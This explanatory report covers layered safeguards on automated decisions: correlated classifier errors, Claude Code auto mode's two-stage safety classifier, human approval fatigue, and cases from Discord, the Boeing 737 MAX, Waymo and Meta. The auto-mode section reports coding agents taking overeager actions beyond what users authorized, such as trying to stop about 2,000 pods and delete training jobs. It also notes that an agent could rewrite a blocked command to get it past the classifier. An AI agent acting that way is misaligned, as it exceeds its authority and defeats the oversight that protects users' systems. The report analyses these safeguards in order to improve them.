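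Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but people disagree on some of the questions, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But differences in question difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

The causes of these correlations are less certain than their size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests three causes: overlapping training data from the public internet, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architectures. Hossain and colleagues found that question difficulty did not explain the correlation between leading models in one data set, but their experiment doesn't identify what did.

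Some easy ways to vary detectors do little to make their errors independent. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random starting points, the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average for different models. Changing the prompt style made no measurable difference on their main data set. Independent errors are also useful only if the added detector is accurate enough. Combining leading models with weaker, openly available ones did add independence, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups, but on the main data set the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

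The platform would probably gain more from a second detector that uses different evidence, such as payment records instead of posts. A shopkeeper who advertises too much will look suspicious in any analysis of posts, but may have ordinary payment records. As with any second check, the engineers would still have to test it on innocent accounts that the first detector has flagged.

### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

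Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Some commands, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands, but in March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. The verdict that triggers an action is "allow", because it lets the command run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, because users can review those edits with version control, software that records every change. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

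1. A fast filter answers yes or no without written reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step. The action runs if this second examination clears it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision and keeps hostile text in those files out of the classifier's input.

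Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic calls the 17% a false-negative rate because it treats "block" as the positive verdict. If the positive verdict is instead "allow", the one that triggers action, the 0.4% is the miss rate and the 17% is a false-positive rate. The 17% is then a failure of soundness, since it counts irreversible commands that ran when they should not have.

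The two stages follow the "either is enough" rule, because an action runs if either stage allows it. The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flagged, which reduces misses, but also about 11% of the overeager ones, which increases wrong actions. The voting formulas predict both effects. The stages are far from independent, since they use the same model and nearly the same input. The second stage still corrects most of the filter's false blocks, presumably because it reasons before it answers.

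The reduction in false blocks makes a large difference over a long task. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions that need checking, and errors are independent, the chance that none is blocked is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%. With the filter alone, the chance is 0.915²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 50 million, and the user could expect 17 false blocks.

Whether this justifies the extra wrong actions depends on how harmful they are. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions is overeager, then over 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks and lets through about 10 more overeager actions, or roughly 780 false blocks prevented for each additional wrong action. The trade is reasonable if a false block wastes a minute and a wrong action destroys a week's work, but not if a wrong action could erase a company's customer records.

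The case for the second stage is stronger because users may switch off a filter that annoys them, just as operators bypass an oversensitive trip. The filter alone would stop 93.4% of overeager actions and both stages together would stop 83%, so the filter would lose its advantage if users had it switched off for more than about 11% of those actions. This is quite possible, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

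The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 81% of overreaching actions went through in a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, who used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

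In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. It considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

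Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. In August 2026 it reported that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study where people caught far fewer. It also reported that a set of attacks by an outside red team got through 7% of the time. These figures come from different test cases, so they don't show how far the original 17% has fallen.

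### Changing what an error costs

Auto mode also limits the harm from its false blocks. The agent receives a reason for each block and can try a safer approach, so a false block usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. An agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average, compared with about 235 if the filter worked alone.

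Allowing another attempt also creates a risk. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The classifier will probably judge similar commands the same way, so repeating a command is less useful, but an agent could rewrite it. This is why the limit of three matters. In unattended runs, where there may be nobody to ask, Anthropic originally ended the run at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts.

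If the classifier's server returns no verdict at all, Claude Code denies the action, which can still run later.

Similarly, instead of deleting an account immediately, the platform could first hold its new posts, then suspend it, and only then delete it. Each step needs its own threshold, given by the break-even rule W/(W + M), where W is the harm of taking the step wrongly and M is the harm it prevents when the account is abusive. The figures below are invented.

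| Step | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented | Lowest probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold new posts for a day | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Suspend an active account | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Delete an active account | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Delete a suspended account | 99 | 0.01 | 99.99% |

The system can hold or suspend accounts on much weaker evidence than it needs for deletion, so it can stop more abuse sooner. A suspended account can't send spam, so deleting it prevents hardly any further harm, and the platform can wait for much better evidence before doing so.

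With two detectors and a β of 5%, the platform would suspend about 509 innocent accounts a month instead of deleting them. By the table's figures, this reduces the harm from about 50,000 units to about 1,000, plus 99 units for each mistake that nobody corrects before deletion. To limit wrong deletions to one a month, staff would have to find and reverse 99.8% of those suspensions in time. That may be achievable, but only if owners learn about the suspension and the platform keeps their data intact.

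A delay protects owners in the same way if the platform uses it to gather evidence. Engineers can build the delay into deletion by hiding an account's data first and erasing it only after a month.

A daily limit on automatic actions reduces the damage from a burst of errors. Two detectors that must agree would normally delete about 27 accounts a day. The managers could cap deletions at 60 a day and have the system alert staff when it reaches the cap. If a time-zone fault flagged 5,000 innocent accounts in one evening, the platform would delete at most 60 of them before someone investigated. If the surge were a real spam attack, the platform could still hold all the accounts' posts while the deletions waited.

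HMRC could have used such a cap when it suspended child benefit. If it had kept to its initial rate of enquiries, it would probably have suspended payments to only a few thousand families by the time it noticed the problem.

How many things an action affects also matters. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop programs on about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands. Its default rules also block mass deletion of cloud storage, and deletion from shared folders by pattern instead of by name.

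### How Discord's upload pause became a ban

Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, had a reversible first step, but a software bug made the system ban users instead. The system compares uploaded images with known harmful material. According to the company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), a match should only pause the user's uploads until a member of the safety team has reviewed the image. Discord had this review because it knew that this kind of matching produces false positives.

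From May 2026, a bug caused the system to ban some accounts instead of pausing their uploads. Reviewers looked at the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans automatically. The bug affected about 8,200 accounts up to the end of June or the first days of July, and about 200 more over the weekend of 4–5 July.

The images included chessboards, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also lists spreadsheets. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) repeats a Reddit user's suggestion that Discord uses perceptual hashing. This technique typically turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbors. This discards most of the detail, so unrelated images with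 similar patterns of light and dark could well seem to match. Discord has not published the exact cause of the false matches.

Some users faced a serious accusation as well as a ban. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) mentions one who reported being permanently suspended for allegedly posting child sexual abuse material, when the image was a Minecraft screenshot.

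The problem became widely known when users complained publicly in early July. By 7 July, Discord had acknowledged the bug, and its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologized. The company said it had restored every affected account and should have noticed sooner. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note on Discord's post disputed that all the accounts had been restored.

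The matcher's false positives would have done little harm if the rest of the system had worked. Discord had two protections against them: a mild first step and a human review that could end it. A single bug in the software that carried out the verdicts made both fail (a common-cause failure), so a better classifier or more careful reviewers would not have restored the cleared accounts.

The bug also lasted for about two months. The affected accounts were only about 0.004% of Discord's monthly users, too few to stand out in an overall count of bans. Counting the accounts that reviewers had cleared but that remained banned would have exposed the fault much earlier. That number should be zero at the end of every day, and an operator can check it automatically without knowing why the classifier made its mistakes.

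## Giving people a part in stopping wrong actions

Discord's reviewers cleared users who had done nothing wrong, but a bug kept the bans in place. A human backup, meaning a person who can approve, stop or reverse an automatic action, often gives less protection than an organization expects. Before relying on one, designers have to decide when the person steps in, then find out how often that person will catch a mistake.

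### Approval and veto

A system can wait for a person to approve an action before taking it, as Claude Code did with its original permission prompts. It can also start acting by itself and let a person veto the action, as when a pilot switches off software that is pushing the aircraft's nose down.

Requiring approval and allowing objections lead to opposite errors when nobody responds. Suppose flu keeps half of the platform's moderators at home. If they have to approve every deletion, abusive accounts stay up until they return, so the absence causes misses. If the system deletes each flagged account after 24 hours unless a moderator objects, the absence causes wrong deletions.

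Approval is the natural choice when nobody can undo the action and waiting does little harm. A veto suits urgent actions, such as shutting off the pump to a tank that is about to overflow. But a veto only stops the part of the action that hasn't happened yet, so if a moderator halts a mass deletion halfway through, half of the accounts are already gone.

### What the person needs

Process engineers have thought about this for decades because chemical plants often rely on operators to respond to alarms. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a consultancy paper on how to count people as safeguards, requires any safeguard to be independent of the event that started the problem and of the other safeguards. It must also be able to do the job, kept in practice, and proven to work as often as the designers assume. The table adapts these conditions to automatic verdicts.

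| The person needs | For approval | For a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | The case can wait until someone has examined it | The person can notice, understand and stop the action before the harm is done |
| **Independent information** | Evidence that the classifier did not use | A sign of trouble that does not come from the same faulty source |
| **Authority** | A refusal really prevents the action | The action stays stopped |
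| **Practice** | Regular experience of wrong verdicts | Drills that reproduce the whole emergency |
| **Capacity** | Enough staff for the busiest hour | Few enough other alarms to notice this one |

Whether a person has enough time to intervene depends on how quickly the harm develops. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) compares the operator's response time with the "process safety time", which runs from the detection of a problem to the point where the plant becomes unsafe. It gives 10 to 15 minutes as the usual allowance for an operator's response. If the plant will become unsafe in 10 seconds, the designers have to automate the response.

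Reviewers can easily lose independent information without noticing. HMRC's staff made every decision to suspend child benefit, but when HMRC dropped the payroll check, the staff lost the evidence that could have contradicted the travel records.

People get less practice as the automatic system improves, because they see fewer real mistakes. *LOPA and Human Factors* recommends testing operators' responses at least once a year, in drills or real events, and showing that the responses are fast enough.

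The process industry has a rough benchmark for how many alarms an operator can handle. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a widely used industry guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An operator would get 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift at the steady rate. After one incident, investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms.

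### The tenfold rule

Designers need to estimate how often the operator will fail. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that in a well-designed system the operator typically fails 1 in every 10 times a response is needed. Designers therefore normally assume that an operator's response reduces the risk tenfold at most. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking all of them, may be able to claim 1 failure in 100, but no better. Both figures are planning conventions and were not measured on any particular crew.

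The credit covers the whole chain from the sensor to the valve that the operator closes. Suppose the alarm equipment fails on 5% of demands, and the operator fails on 5% of the alarms that sound. The chain then works on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of demands and fails on 9.75%, which is just enough for a tenfold reduction. If the equipment alone failed on 10% of demands, even a perfect operator could not achieve more than a tenfold reduction.

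Once a plant claims more than tenfold, the regulator treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The plant then has to meet the process industry's standard for such systems. HSE's guidance on control systems lists what this involves for an alarm:

- The alarm system meets safety integrity level 1 or 2.
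- It is independent of the ordinary process controls, and of other alarms that don't meet the same standard.
- Each alarm has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the operator has trained in it.
- The alarm is easy to tell from others, has the highest priority and stays on view for as long as it is active.
- The plant states how much work the operator will have and how well the operator will perform, and verifies both.

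Rajeshkumar M. adds that a higher claim needs a human reliability analysis, a structured estimate of how often people make a given mistake. HSE warns that such estimates need expert users and can be wrong.

When designers claim too much credit for an alarm, they weaken the other safeguards. In the earlier fuel-tank example, a trip that failed once in 200 demands was good enough because an operator stopped nine overfills in ten. If the operator stops only half of them, the trip has to act 1,000 times in 20,000 years instead of 200, and the owners should expect five spills in that time instead of one.

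### Reviewers on the platform

The platform's detector flags 9,999 innocent accounts a month. If moderators must approve each deletion and they catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, about 1,000 innocent owners still lose their accounts each month. The next table also shows what happens if several detectors must agree before an account reaches the moderators, assuming that 5% of each detector's false positives come from a shared cause.

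| Detectors that must agree | Innocent accounts sent to moderators | Wrong deletions if moderators catch 9 in 10 | Wrong deletions if moderators catch 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,999 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two | 509 | 51 | 5 |
| Three | 500 | 50 | 5 |

None of these combinations meets the limit of one wrong deletion a month. To meet it as the second check after a single detector, the moderators would have to be a hundred times more reliable than the best figure HSE accepts for an operator. The managers would do better to have the moderators approve suspensions instead of deletions, because staff can reverse a suspension if the owner appeals.

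The tenfold figure also comes from a different job. An operator who answers a high-level alarm usually has one well-rehearsed action to take, while a moderator has to judge whether a stranger is a spammer. The platform can measure its own rate by adding flagged accounts it knows to be innocent to the moderators' queue, without identifying them, and counting how many the moderators would delete.

Overwork would lower that rate. Moderators would need about 900 hours a month to review everything that one detector flags. With half the staff needed, they would either fall behind or spend half as long on each account, which would make the assumed rate of nine in ten less plausible.

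### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When MCAS classified the angle of attack as too high, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A false positive would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

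*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement at any time with switches on the control wheel, but the software gave another nose-down command five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. To stop the movement for good, the pilots had to recognize what was happening and use a separate pair of cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor.

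On three flights, the left sensor gave a far higher reading than the right one, and MCAS acted on the false value.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | About 20° | Countered several commands, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 commands in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
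| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches while the nose was still trimmed down, and later reconnected the motor | All 157 people on board died |

The Ethiopian crew seem to have found the right switches, but too late to restore normal trim with the motor. They had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the pilots, which suggests the motor had been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

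Boeing had considered unintended activation when it designed the software. It classed this failure in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of the FAA's four severity classes, because it assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It expected them to notice the turning trim wheel or the heavier controls, hold the aircraft level and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

Because Boeing assumed the crew would cope, it was in effect allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure. A chemical plant that relied on an operator would normally be allowed a rate only ten times higher, though the comparison is rough because aircraft manufacturers don't calculate an allowance for pilots in this way. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would also have brought in the FAA's rule against single failures, which software that relied on one sensor could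 hardly have met.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and watched how pilots responded. But they didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots didn't experience its other effects. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once.

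In this common-cause failure, one bad reading triggered the wrong action and also distracted the people who were supposed to stop it. A test that reproduces the wrong action without the distraction will overestimate how reliably people can stop it.

Boeing was only partly at fault. Its assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and it used them for all its models, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck other aircraft too. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed to evaluate how likely human error was with a particular design.

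The earlier Lion Air crew showed that pilots could control the fault, but even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They countered several commands before they recognized the pattern, and the captain once switched the motor back on, which brought the problem back almost immediately.

The FAA (2020) cleared the aircraft to fly again after Boeing had made these changes, among others:

- MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors, with safeguards against activation by a faulty one.
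- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so it no longer keeps overruling the pilots.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose with the column.
- A separate monitor detects wrong stabilizer commands from the flight computers and shuts them down.
- An alert that the two sensors disagree works on every aircraft. Previously, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

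Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received more training. But the FAA's central requirement was that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots can still stop the automatic action, but the new design relies much less on their doing so.

US law requires more changes to the 737 MAX, including an additional, computed source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties the deadlines to the certification of another model, the 737-10. New 737 MAX aircraft must have the changes one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and no 737 MAX may fly without them after three years. The 737-10 was still uncertified in December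 2025.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

People who approve routine actions soon start agreeing out of habit, because almost every request is harmless. This is often called approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Anthropic tested this in 2026, before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, where a verdict of "allow" triggers the automatic action.

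The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers failed on more than 86% of the dangerous commands, whereas designers of process plants normally assume that an operator fails on 10% of alarms. The jobs differ, because an alarm tells the operator that something is wrong, while a permission prompt looks the same whether or not the command is safe. But a designer who assumed that such prompts would reduce the number of dangerous commands getting through by a factor of ten would have been badly wrong, since the testers alone would have reduced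 it by a factor of about 1.16.

People would also have added little to the classifier. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so requiring both to approve a command before it runs would have cut the number getting through by about 5%, to 110. If the testers' failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116, or about 16.

If each tester's result counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. If many testers saw the same few commands, chance could explain more of it. Most likely, some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. The platform would have the same problem with its shopkeepers.

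The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, but fatigue or habit is a plausible cause of the drop. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic sees signs of the same habit among its customers, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe. A stronger sign is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may have more reasons to disagree with a plan, but they also see fewer plans than prompts, and each plan gives them something to think about. At some point, 62% of users have also turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

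Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The experiment is also limited because the testers worked in an artificial environment, with no data of their own to lose. Someone about to change a live customer database might read the command more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers accept fewer interruptions, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study shows that an organization can't assume people review carefully just because they have to click "approve",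 but it doesn't show how well careful reviewers would do.

A better classifier can therefore weaken the platform's human check. With one detector, about 92% of flagged accounts are innocent, so a tired moderator may start clearing accounts out of habit and miss abusive ones. If the engineers improve the detectors until 99% of flagged accounts are abusive, a moderator who approves every deletion will rarely be wrong and will get almost no practice at spotting innocent accounts. The managers could reduce the problem by asking moderators for fewer approvals and showing them evidence that the detectors did not use, such as the owner's reply to a warning.

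### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

People sometimes stop a machine's mistake when the stakes are extremely high. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command center for satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more. With only minutes to decide, Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the alerts.

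Petrov had several things a human backup needs. In later interviews, he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar also did not confirm the launches. None of this information came from the satellites. He also had the authority to report the warning as false. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

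Petrov's case proves that a person with independent information can correct an error that a machine reports with high confidence, but it is almost no evidence of how often people do so. Even if officers in his position made the right call only 5% of the time, a single attempt would have a 5% chance of success. The case is also famous because it went well, and a disaster might have left few people to study it.

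Petrov's correct decision in 1983 does not show that he could tell a false alarm from a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, but would have missed any real attack. To measure how reliable a human backup is, an organization has to test it many times, with both false and correct warnings.

### Waymo's remote staff during a power cut

Even a careful, well-informed reviewer cannot help while a request waits in a queue. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Reports attributed the stops to overloaded remote staff, and Waymo's accounts largely confirm this.

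A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes it asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The verdict that triggers the action is "safe to proceed", and the car waits for the worker's answer, so the worker approves the action before the car takes it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but also that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion.

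According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual level and answers became slower. Some cars stayed at intersections, waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The number of stranded cars is less certain. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But according to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so the county seems to have counted stops as cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other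 causes, such as ordinary congestion, so not all 1,593 were unanswered requests.

Waiting did harm when many cars did it at once, although it was meant to be the safe choice and probably is for a single car at a quiet crossing. The county authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A system that asks for approval therefore needs a safe way to wait, such as pulling over.

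Waymo's staffing shows why a surge was hard to handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. They answer requests for help as they arrive and don't watch the cars continuously. This can work well as long as different cars need help at different times. Whether 70 workers are enough depends on how often cars request help, but none of the seven companies a US senator questioned would say how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

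Suppose ten workers answer requests from cars, and each request takes one minute. Together they can answer 600 an hour. If 300 requests an hour normally arrive, half of the workers' time is free. If a power cut triples the number to 900, then after one hour 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach a worker. Staffing for twice the average load did not prevent the queue, because the power cut made all the cars send requests at once.

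Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which lets the cars there cross with fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge those crossings well enough on their own. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, instead calls for federal rules that would guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

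More staff might not have cleared every street. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. Remote workers who deal with each car separately can't easily do that.

The platform's moderators could face a similar surge. The time-zone fault that flagged 5,000 innocent accounts in one evening would give them about 417 hours of work. Under an approval rule, none of those accounts would disappear before review, but their owners might be unable to post for days. The managers should decide in advance how long an account may stay on hold, and have the system alert an engineer when the queue grows unusually fast. An engineer who finds the fault can release all 5,000 accounts at once.

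## Appeals, reversal and the legal right to a human decision

A moderator who reviews a flagged account sees only what the platform has recorded. An appeal lets the owner explain what the record leaves out, such as a holiday that made the log-ins look suspicious. Appeals are a human backup that the affected person has to start, so they work only if that person finds out about the decision, objects to it and reaches someone who can reverse it.

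### What makes an appeal a safeguard

An appeal can correct a wrong action only if four things happen:

1. The notice tells the person what the system decided and why.
2. The appeal reaches someone who did not make the first decision and has the power to change it.
3. The answer arrives before the harm becomes permanent.
4. The organization restores what it took.

People can't rebut an accusation they don't understand. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) describes two cases from New Zealand. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer, received a notice about exploiting others for profit, which included sex trafficking and forced labour as examples. He suspects a post looking for a paid babysitter triggered it. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach, learned only after nine months that the trigger was a post showing her toddler running around at the beach.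 She thinks Meta was right to flag it but could have just asked her to remove it.

The second condition rules out running the same record through the same software again. An appeal needs new evidence or a different judge, preferably both, and the judge needs the authority to reverse the decision. For HK01's *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！*, a Hong Kong article on recovering suspended accounts, a reporter paid for access to Meta's human support staff. The reporter found that the staff could not unlock accounts themselves and could only forward cases to an internal team, and put the success rate at about half.

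Delay adds to the harm even when the appeal succeeds. McDowall could not pause his Facebook advertisements while he was locked out, so Meta charged him $1,319 for them between May and late October. He estimates he also lost more than $6,000 in bookings. A successful appeal also helps little if the organization has erased the account's contents, or if its software fails to lift the ban, as happened at Discord.

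An appeal saves an account only if all four conditions are met, so their success rates multiply. Suppose the platform suspends the 509 innocent accounts that its two detectors wrongly flag each month, and deletes them after 30 days unless the owner wins an appeal. If 95% of owners see the notice, 60% of those appeal, reviewers recognize 90% of the innocent ones, and restoration works 98% of the time, appeals save 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 50%, of the accounts, and about 250 innocent owners still lose theirs each month.

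Perfect reviewers would save only 28 more accounts. If every owner who saw the notice appealed, the platform would save another 171. The weak point is the rule that the platform deletes an account if its owner does not reply. A similar rule affected families who did not reply to HMRC. The managers would do better to require new evidence of abuse before deleting these accounts.

### Meta's account bans in 2026

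Meta runs the largest system of this kind and can permanently disable a Facebook or Instagram account that it judges to have violated its rules. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions.

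*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which many users say that Meta banned them wrongly and ignored their appeals. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and said they could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community organization, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper stepped in.

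WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports two similar accusations against women in Maryland, who also got their accounts back after reporters contacted Meta. By late October 2026, nearly 67,000 people had signed a petition against wrongful bans, and HK01 reports another wave of suspensions from 3 November.

These cases are good evidence that wrong bans happen and that an official appeal can fail even when an email from a journalist gets the ban reversed. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens, because the people who write to newspapers and sign petitions are those with a grievance.

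On 4 June 2026 the Board published its first decision on the banning of a whole account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But the Board stressed that its decision was no blanket endorsement of how Meta bans people, and raised "due process concerns" about the wider system:

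- **Unclear rules.** Users have to piece together the rules from several pages, some of which conflict. One page says a 30-day restriction can follow five strikes, and another says ten.
- **No middle step.** Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which it had done to this account ten times. The Board suggests a read-only period instead.
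- **Weak appeals.** Users should be able to give written reasons. An appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. Human review in borderline cases matters most where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

The Board was just as concerned about a missed case. Meta did not review the threats promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Most people don't know anyone at Meta, so the targets of abuse also need a way to challenge a decision.

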